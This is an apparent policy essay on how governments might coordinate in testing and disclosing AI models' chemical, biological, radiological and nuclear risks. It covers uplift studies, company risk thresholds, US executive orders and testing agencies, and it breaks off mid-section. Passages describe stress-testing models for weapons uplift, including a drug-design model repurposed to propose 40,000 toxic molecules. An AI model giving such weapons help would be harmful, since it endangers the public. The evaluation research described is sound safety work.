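# International coordination on evaluating and disclosing AI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

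## What the risk is and why states would coordinate on it

Governments usually class chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Since about 2023, officials in several countries have worried that advanced AI could help people build them. A few governments now test AI models for that danger, including Britain, through its AI Security Institute, and the United States, through a testing centre at its standards agency, NIST. Companies sell the same models in many countries, so officials have also begun to discuss whether to run these tests together, which results to publish, and how to share the rest confidentially.

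### Four weapons, different obstacles

A chemical weapon poisons people. A biological weapon infects them or poisons them with a toxin from a living thing. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon gets its force from splitting or fusing atoms. Most of what an attacker can get from an AI model is information, so the model's importance depends on how much a lack of information holds the attacker back.

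The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is usually getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which states make in large plants and guard closely. The basic physics has been public for decades. A radiological weapon is simpler, but it too depends on material that governments license and track. Advice alone cannot overcome a shortage of material, though it might still help a state that already has a weapons programme. Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* that public debate about AI and nuclear weapons has centred on command and control, the systems through which leaders would order a launch. Governments also keep much of the work on nuclear and radiological weapons secret, so the thin public record on these risks is weak evidence that they are small.

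Quantity is less of an obstacle for biological weapons because organisms reproduce. Much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill, which sustained advice from an AI system might help with. For this reason, most of the public evidence on AI and weapons concerns biology.

Chemistry falls somewhere between, as two cases that Marc-Michael Blum discusses in the chemical chapter of Reinhold and colleagues show. The Islamic State group had money, territory and people, and it made a chemical agent of poor quality. It had little success with the agent because it never learned to turn it into a working weapon. In Germany in 2018, a supporter of the group with no laboratory experience made a small amount of a toxin by following instructions from contacts on a messaging service. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone. Blum accepts that an AI system could in principle have given him similar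 instructions for making the toxin, but doubts that the device he planned would have spread much of it in active form.

States, by contrast, already have trained chemists, and Blum thinks AI would help them mainly to design new agents under cover of ordinary drug research. Small amounts for an assassination are easy to hide, but a programme large enough for war is much harder because it needs special munitions, storage and trained troops, whether or not the chemists used AI.

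### Models, tests and safeguards

Two kinds of AI matter here. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can handle a wide variety of tasks, and the most capable of them at any given time are called frontier models. Specialised biological models learn from biological data, such as protein structures or DNA, and scientists use them to predict or design molecules. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems that operate specialised tools for the user, so that someone without training can use the tools by typing requests in plain language. Testing a general-purpose model alone would miss what it can do with those tools.

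An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Evaluators would most like to know a model's uplift, the extra help it gives a person beyond a baseline such as internet search. To measure uplift directly, researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. The internet baseline matters because much of the relevant science is in the open literature.

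Nearly all of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A model cannot verify whether a question about agricultural chemicals comes from a farmer or from someone planning an attack. Stricter safeguards will therefore stop more attackers but also turn away more legitimate scientists.

Safeguards also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot then recall it or monitor how people use it. Open release is normal for biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the highest-performing tools. A separate study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

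### How strong the evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared scientific position. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. It describes some parts of the chemical and biological risk with confidence and openly acknowledges uncertainty about others.

Bengio and colleagues are confident that general-purpose models can give detailed, relevant information, including help with laboratory problems that scientists usually learn to solve only through practice. On many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, models now match or beat experts. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because of possible CBRN misuse.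 OpenAI and Anthropic both described this as a precaution. Each had set a threshold in advance, a level of capability that is supposed to trigger some action. Neither company had definite evidence that its model had crossed its threshold, but neither could rule it out, partly because of the limits of the tests.

The report's conclusions about how this affects the chance of an actual attack are much less certain. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. A more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Newer models may explain the difference, but the earlier studies also had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers. Experts also disagree about whether the help would be greater for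 novices who could not otherwise begin or for trained people who would work faster. Chemical risk has been tested less than biological risk. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since.

Universities and companies cannot resolve all of this uncertainty by doing more research. A realistic experiment on weapons development could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, so researchers often test harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The findings can also be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Much of the relevant data is classified, especially data about other states' activities. Governments have the clearances and legal authority that outside researchers lack, which is a large part of why they are involved in this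 work.

Evidence about chemical risk can be hard to check and interpret. In a well-known study, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, working with a Swiss federal laboratory and King's College London, took a model it used to design drugs and had it propose toxic molecules instead. The model produced 40,000. The company sensibly kept the list private, but as the chemist Blum points out, this means nobody else can check whether the molecules are as toxic as the model predicted. Blum and some other chemists have also argued that the exercise matters less than it seems, because an attacker has little reason to develop and test a new poison when existing ones are toxic enough.

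That is one version of a broader sceptical view that making and using such weapons remains hard whatever information a model provides. An attacker still has to get equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult procedures without being noticed. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's office for countering these weapons, took a similar view in an interview with Nover, *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She called such threats low in probability and high in impact, said that physically creating a weapon "remains hard", and said that studying AI closely had left her more sanguine.

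Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons fill the headlines while Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. They blame the imbalance partly on the loss of American experts who used to keep such discussions tied to technical fact. Their complaint about priorities is fair, but it does not settle how much help a current model gives, which has to be tested by experiment. The point about physical barriers is stronger. It suggests that high scores on knowledge tests overstate the danger, possibly by a lot, and that the most valuable studies are those in which people carry out physical tasks.

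### Where the proposal came from

Officials in Washington were hearing warnings about AI and biology by 2023. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes a visit that year by Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, to the government offices next to the West Wing of the White House.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.4 (Federal Register, 2023) deals with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons, and how AI could help to counter them. The secretary was to consult the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators, then report to the president on which types of model posed a risk and how the government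 should oversee their training, release and use. Biden also told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. Officials were to write a framework for screening the orders and customers of companies that make DNA to order, and agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it. These were domestic measures concerned with risks to the United States, and section 4.4 names no foreign partner.

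Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, the office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and it became public in June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes its warning about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". The office concentrated on chemistry and biology because, Callahan told Nover, AI-assisted innovation was further along in those fields and some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy, which has the expertise on radiological and nuclear threats, was preparing a separate classified report.

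Several of the recommendations concerned information sharing, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* gives the fullest public account of them. The office wanted federal agencies to agree on what to classify when AI and CBRN overlap. It proposed a standard framework under which outside evaluators would test models before release and developers would report hazards found afterwards. Evaluators who passed background checks or held clearances would get government training on the threats. The office also called for common test questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and for criteria for keeping the most sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that models could learn from.

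The recommendation on safe reporting was for a "safe harbor", a promise that people who report a danger in good faith will not be prosecuted for it. Callahan said it might cover people in laboratories or sales departments who notice something odd, as well as researchers who accidentally create a new hazard and might otherwise keep quiet. She thought protecting them from civil or criminal action might require new regulation, although her office was not initially asking for new powers. She also briefly mentioned interest in "some allied response in terms of establishing best practices", which would extend the idea beyond American policy.

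Little of this system survives. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. In the same document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he told his policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. The Homeland Security report made only recommendations, so it contained no rules to repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's later Executive Order 14409 provides only for voluntary evaluations and deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The paper also describes a shift from AI safety towards AI security.

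The office that wrote the report has also closed. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, attributes the closure to the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 spending law, which moved the office's staff and money to other parts of the department. Training went to the emergency management agency and radiation detection to the border agency. Coyle thinks some of these moves make sense but expects the subject to lose influence now that a civil-service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary.

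Staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted a White House biosecurity team that had as many as 30 people at the end of Biden's term. By August 2026, the administration was trying to rebuild its defences against bioweapons, partly because of fears about AI, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

### Reasons to work across borders, and reasons not to

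The simplest argument for coordination is that people in many countries use the same models. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week by the end of 2025. If British testers find that a model gives dangerous help, the finding matters just as much in Kenya or Japan, where nobody may have run the test. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because a government that lets a developer publish a dangerous one has in effect made the decision for every other government, and nobody can reverse it. An epidemic that began with such a model could also spread across borders.

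States also have reason to coordinate because few people are qualified to evaluate CBRN risk. A useful evaluator has to understand both AI and weapons, and needs a security clearance to see the most relevant material. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies, with the US government "playing catch-up". Those companies, according to Homeland Security, have "inconsistent access" to people who know chemical and biological threats. If the United States struggles to staff this work, smaller countries are unlikely to manage it alone. The evaluation methods are also immature. Blum wants Europe to fund reproducible ways to rate the risk through fast, continuous projects, because a three-year study would be out of date by the time it finished. A dozen governments developing those methods separately would duplicate a lot of work.

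The first argument for each state testing models on its own is secrecy. A report detailed enough for a foreign laboratory to repeat the test may also show an attacker where a model is most useful. Each additional government that receives the report adds people who could leak it and computers it could be stolen from.

Rivalry makes coordination harder, because some of the governments that might receive evaluation results could use the weapons themselves. Blum worries about states that hide chemical programmes behind seemingly legitimate drug companies, or buy struggling start-ups for their technology. A careful account of what AI can do for a weapons programme could help such a government pursue one. Even friendly states compete over AI, and may not want one another's officials examining their leading companies' models.

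Laws also differ between jurisdictions. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it a legal duty, so a tester in one country may be able to demand access that a tester in another can only request. The Homeland Security recommendations also point to a problem within the United States, where agencies in 2024 had no common guidance on what to classify in this field. Officials will struggle to share a finding with other countries if they cannot agree among themselves on how to label it. The fate of the office and the order also gives allies reason for caution, since a partner's whole programme can disappear within a couple of years.

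Secrecy and rivalry are strong reasons not to share the details of a dangerous result, but much weaker reasons not to agree on definitions, agree on how to design a fair test, or tell an ally, without giving details, that a model has crossed a risk threshold. People who suspect that the danger is exaggerated also have reason to support this limited cooperation. A large, well-run uplift study is as useful to them as to people who fear the danger, and such studies are expensive enough to be worth sharing.

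Officials face the tasks of this work in roughly the following order. Governments first have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and what test results call for action. Their testers then need access to the models and legal authority to test them. The tests have to be similar enough for countries to interpret each other's results, and testers have to repeat them after release, as developers update their models and users find new uses for them. Someone must then decide what to publish and what to withhold. Unpublished findings can go to allies that have a safe way to receive them. Some of the work belongs with the United Nations and the bodies that administer the weapons treaties. The hardest task is maintaining communication with rivals, who build powerful models of their own.

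## Agree on which capabilities are dangerous and what result calls for action

Whoever writes a threshold for CBRN risk has to specify five things: who the model would be helping, what kind of help counts, what that person could have done without it, how much harm could follow, and what somebody must do if a model crosses the threshold. Small changes in these answers can change whether a model crosses it. For example, a chatbot that teaches a first-year student a lot may teach a professional chemist nothing. If the threshold doesn't require a response, nobody has to act when a tester reports that a model has crossed it.

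### What ministers and companies promised in Seoul

Governments came closest to a common definition on 22 May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit. They recognised that a model without adequate safeguards could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with "the development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with the means of delivering them.

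This settles little, because "non-state actors" covers both a lone amateur and a well-funded group with trained chemists. The ministers did not define "meaningfully", put a number on "severe", name a baseline or attach an action. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and any help a model might give to a state's weapons programme. But they planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Chinese officials took part in the discussions, but China is not listed as a signatory.

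Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had made their own commitments the day before. AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. Each would take input from its home government "as appropriate". If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

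So the companies' text specifies an action, which the ministers' text does not. But the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and only general-purpose models are covered, not specialised biological tools. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, written for the research organisation RAND, Lee (2026) tries to fill that gap with an "if-then" scheme that pairs each hazardous capability of a biological tool with a policy response.

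### What governments have agreed since

There has been very little public progress since the Seoul summit, and no joint CBRN threshold has appeared. When the Paris summit opened in February 2025, experts were still discussing how to start. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held an official side event there with RAND for policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity specialists and staff of the government AI safety institutes. According to NTI (2025), one aim was a shared framework for understanding which thresholds in AI development present unacceptable biological risks. Participants stressed that technical experts needed to agree on red lines, and that somebody then had to build political support for them. They produced no red line that day, and the meeting dealt only with biology.

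Lawmakers have mostly relied on thresholds that companies set for themselves. The EU's Code of Practice names CBRN as one of four systemic risks, as Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, and developers who sign it send regulators their own safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Under these rules, a company with a vague threshold is at less risk of a penalty than one with a precise threshold.

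The US federal government now has thresholds of some kind but has not published them. President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, and the leading companies agreed to it at the White House in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide which models the framework covers. People outside the process cannot tell whether it includes a threshold for chemical or biological weapons.

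Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for stronger internal controls on risks that include biosecurity, but leaves each company largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Some observers doubt that governments will get much further. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 2026) describes a "leadership vacuum" on the same subject. But a common definition requires much less of governments than a treaty does.

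### How companies word their thresholds

Most of the detailed wording therefore comes from developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three CBRN tiers. A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or a minor advantage to experts. A Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the assistance against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI counts harm as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion.

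OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an overlapping document, is the clearest about what action follows. The company commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the definition of High doesn't specify whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The definition of Tier 2 is unclear in the same way.

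Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The web page *CB Threat Models* quotes the threshold for known weapons, CB-1, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use these weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". According to the page, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model has probably crossed that threshold.

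Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears higher, because a model could help a moderately resourced team a good deal without being able to replace those specialists.

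Google DeepMind uses what it calls Critical Capability Levels. It narrowed the levels' definitions to the threats that need the strictest handling (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some domains. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), Frontier Risk welcomes the addition but observes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

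Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights went furthest towards turning such language into numbers, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The table shows their criteria beside three of the definitions above.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Weapons covered | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
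| AI Seoul Summit | Any non-state actor | None given | Chemical, biological | "Severe", no figure |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novice with basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known chemical, biological | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Person with, for example, a science degree | None in the definition | Known chemical, biological | "Catastrophic", no figure |
| Gupta and colleagues | Person with some coursework but no completed degree in the field (little or none for nuclear) | Public tools such as internet search | All four | At least 100 casualties |

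A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a government laboratory recruits people who have taken one college chemistry course and gives them a written planning exercise, which experts mark out of 100. Participants with an ordinary search engine average 40, while those with the model average 48, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance.

Gupta and colleagues require a gain of at least 10% of the scale, so they would not count a gain of 8 points as material. OpenAI would compare the model with the tools available in 2021. If people limited to those tools would have averaged 33, the gain is 15 points, and OpenAI's staff could reasonably decide that the model had reached Tier 2. The user in Anthropic's example has a degree, so the laboratory would have to guess how graduates might have done. An official with only the Seoul statement could argue either side.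 None of Tier 2, CB-1 and the Seoul wording would have covered an exercise on radioactive material.

Loose wording is common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The scores cover only the documents, some of which the companies have since replaced, and do not measure how carefully the companies behaved. Given these results, a government probably could not adopt an existing company threshold and expect other countries' testers to apply it the same way.

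### A test with the line fixed in advance

Gupta and colleagues argue that earlier studies were hard to compare because each defined a novice, a baseline and a worrying result differently. They propose that evaluators write down these definitions before collecting any data. Evaluators would specify who may take part, with a minimum and maximum level of training for each type of weapon. They would also specify which kinds of attack the study covers and how large an improvement counts as material uplift.

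The researchers tried this on an unreleased model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Some had the model from the start, and others had only internet search. A further group planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. This design separates how much a model helps create a plan from how much it helps improve one, and in at least one domain the two moved in opposite directions. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appear in both comparisons.

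Only the radiological results met that test. Biology, which gets most of the public attention, showed the least uplift. Yet in all four domains, the experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in between 19% and 69% of the plans they rated, above the researchers' threshold of 10%. A government that used expert-level instruction as its threshold would have declared the model dangerous in all four domains, while one that used material uplift would have acted on radiological risk alone.

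Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds. The company's staff helped write the criteria and reported the outcome, so an independent repetition would be very valuable. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The scores are experts' opinions of what would have worked, and they are weak evidence of whether a novice could have obtained or handled the material. The cut-offs are also partly subjective. The researchers chose the 10% figure for expert-level instruction after talking to their experts, and another panel might have chosen 30%. Other governments could adopt the practice of setting such figures before testing, when nobody yet knows which result will be inconvenient.

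### Which kind of line to draw

Officials have to choose between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold requires testers to find out what a model can do. A risk threshold also requires them to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards would stop them and how bad the result would be. The Seoul commitments allow either. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the most risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, as older dangerous industries do. Risk is the better measure in principle, because a well-guarded model is less dangerous than an unguarded one with the same abilities. But CBRN attacks are so rare that any probability would be largely a guess, and stating that guess as a precise number could be worse than describing the risk in words.

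Capability is a more practical starting point than risk for agreement between countries. A model has much the same abilities everywhere, but the risk it poses depends on each country's policing, laboratory controls and enemies. Governments could agree on a capability threshold and still decide separately how much risk to accept. The distinction between capability and risk matters less for open-weight models, because nobody can count on their safeguards.

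A harder choice is whether to measure what a model can do in absolute terms or only what it adds to existing tools. The marginal measure is fairer because it doesn't count information already available in a library against a model. But it can miss growing risk if the baseline moves. If the threshold is 10 points and each new model adds 6 over the best tools already on the market, no model ever crosses it, yet after five releases users have tools that score 30 points higher than when testing began. Stelling and colleagues raise a version of this concern, noting that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

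OpenAI avoids the problem by fixing its baseline at 2021. But the comparison gets more artificial every year, because it is hard to recruit people who have never learned anything from a chatbot or to give them the internet as it was then. A sensible compromise would be to report both the gain over a fixed year and the gain over whatever is available now. Officials could use the first to judge how far the danger has grown, and the second to judge how much would change if they held back this particular model.

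Another question is who may read the threshold. The American order of June 2026 allows officials to classify the process that determines which models the framework covers, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. There is a decent case for keeping detailed test criteria secret, as there is for detailed results. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint, since they cannot prepare for a threshold they have not seen.

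The critics are right that governments should publish their definitions of dangerous capabilities, but probably wrong if they want everything published. OpenAI and Anthropic have published definitions that specify the user and the kind of help without giving a would-be attacker anything useful. A government could do the same and keep the test questions and detailed scoring classified. If it also classifies the definition, an ally without access cannot know whether its own tests measure the same capability.

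### Triggers agreed beforehand, and how they age

Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, thinks the missing part is the action. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, recalls learning from the Situation Room one night in 2023 that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said to wait, because his team had already agreed that the signal for a pandemic would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. The rule kept them from overreacting and would also have kept them from dismissing a real outbreak.

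He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and offers three triggers, each paired with an action:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to get past experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. This calls for independent testers to examine models before release.
- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarking and tracing in biological design tools.
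- AI proves to have substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and by laboratories that outsiders can use remotely.

These are better triggers than a high score on a knowledge test, because each concerns the step from information to physical work, where sceptics say the real obstacles lie. The actions paired with them are weaker. In the bird flu case, the trigger would have released billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Tracing tools, by contrast, have to exist before anyone orders the sequence, or nobody will notice that the trigger has been met. Much of Panjabi's list is equipment for detecting the danger, and governments would still have to decide how to respond once they detect it.

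The usual reply to proposals like his is that fixed thresholds become outdated, and the companies' own experience supports this. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In 2025 it split its threshold for AI that automates AI research into two levels and added another for AI that helps moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By February 2026 it admitted that "confidently ruling out" the research threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* describes similar uncertainty about biology. Gupta and colleagues expect that their scoring rules and cut-offs will need recalibrating as models improve. Once most leading models have crossed a threshold such as CB-1, it no longer distinguishes between them.

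OpenAI partly addresses the uncertainty by counting a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, as it did in 2025. This is cautious, but a reported crossing may then reflect either a dangerous model or a test too weak to rule out the danger. A foreign government told only that a threshold was crossed would need to know which.

These problems don't defeat Panjabi's proposal. His bird flu trigger was a real-world event that would have meant the same thing ten years earlier, whereas test scores go out of date much faster. Governments could agree on a fixed event and response and let their scientists revise the tests that detect the event, especially if testers keep repeating them after release. The revisions need to be public. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and an outsider cannot easily tell this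 from honest updating without a log of changes and reasons.

### The gap on radiological and nuclear weapons

Hardly any of this public work covers radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 policy still had thresholds for all four types, but CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI includes all four in its risk category but defines Tier 2 by chemical and biological threats. Scarce material and secrecy are familiar obstacles, and OpenAI also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It is still researching how such threats might arise and consulting national security officials about how to assess them.

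That is a fair position for nuclear weapons, and governments may well have their own classified thresholds. It is less convincing for simpler radiological weapons. The Amazon study is a single exercise on paper, but it is one of the few public tests to cover all four types, and it found material uplift only in a field for which the Seoul ministers, OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's CB-1 set no threshold.

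## Get access to the models and the authority to test them

Once a government has decided what to look for, it needs a model to test. It can ask the developer for access, pass a law requiring the developer to cooperate, or pay for or download the model as any customer would.

Most government testing before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers. A willing developer can give testers a version with fewer safeguards, which matters a lot for CBRN work because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question. The developer can also fix problems before the public gets the model. But the developer chooses which models to share and for how long, and it faces no penalty if it stops sharing them.

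A legal duty takes that choice away, but European and American legislators have mostly required developers to test their own models and report the results. Few laws let officials examine the model itself, and a regulator with that power still needs staff with the skills to do it.

Testers can buy access to a released model or download it without anyone's permission, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. If they pay for an online service, the developer's safeguards stay on and the developer's staff may be able to see their questions, which is awkward if those are sensitive. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, including classified ones, for as long as they like.

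### The American testing centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. It had an initial budget of $10 million and a consortium of more than 280 members, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It had no regulatory powers, so it needed companies' consent to test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first formal agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release.

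Biden gave the institute a more specific job that October in a national security memorandum, summarised by the Center for Health Security (2024). The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, became the government's main contact for "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", including tests for biological risks. The institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release and to check whether the models could speed up biological weapons development. The deadline fell about three months after President Trump took office.

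NIST's staff know much more about measurement than about weapons, so in November 2024 the institute formed an interagency group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its members came from the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Their remit included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security as well as cyberattacks. This arrangement was sensible because companies dealt with one office, which could call on people with clearances elsewhere in government.

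In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre kept its job of testing models with companies' consent. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the department's *Super Intelligence* page, and CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

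NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Radiological and nuclear weapons are not listed, though "such as" means they could still be included. CAISSI also works with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests. NIST does not name the health agencies, which were on the 2024 taskforce, among these partners.

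CAISI's mandate also complicates work with allies, because the agency must represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The European Union's AI Office would likely turn to CAISI for technical help with an American model, but CAISI is instructed to resist the kind of regulation the AI Office enforces. The two could still agree on how to run a test, though they would find it harder to cooperate on a result that might lead the EU to restrict an American company's product.

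CAISI does not always need an agreement with the developer to test a model. The centre's news pages at NIST list assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, promised in Seoul to set its own risk thresholds, and an American agency can now examine its models whether or not it kept that promise.

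Government purchasing can also give evaluators a way to test models. CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. A developer that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to accept these tests. But agencies mainly want to know whether a product is safe and useful for their own staff, and a model could meet both requirements while still giving a member of the public dangerous help with chemistry.

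### Executive Order 14409 and its focus on hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after withdrawing an earlier version. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to concern that the earlier text could hurt American competitiveness. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a second voluntary route alongside CAISSI's agreements.

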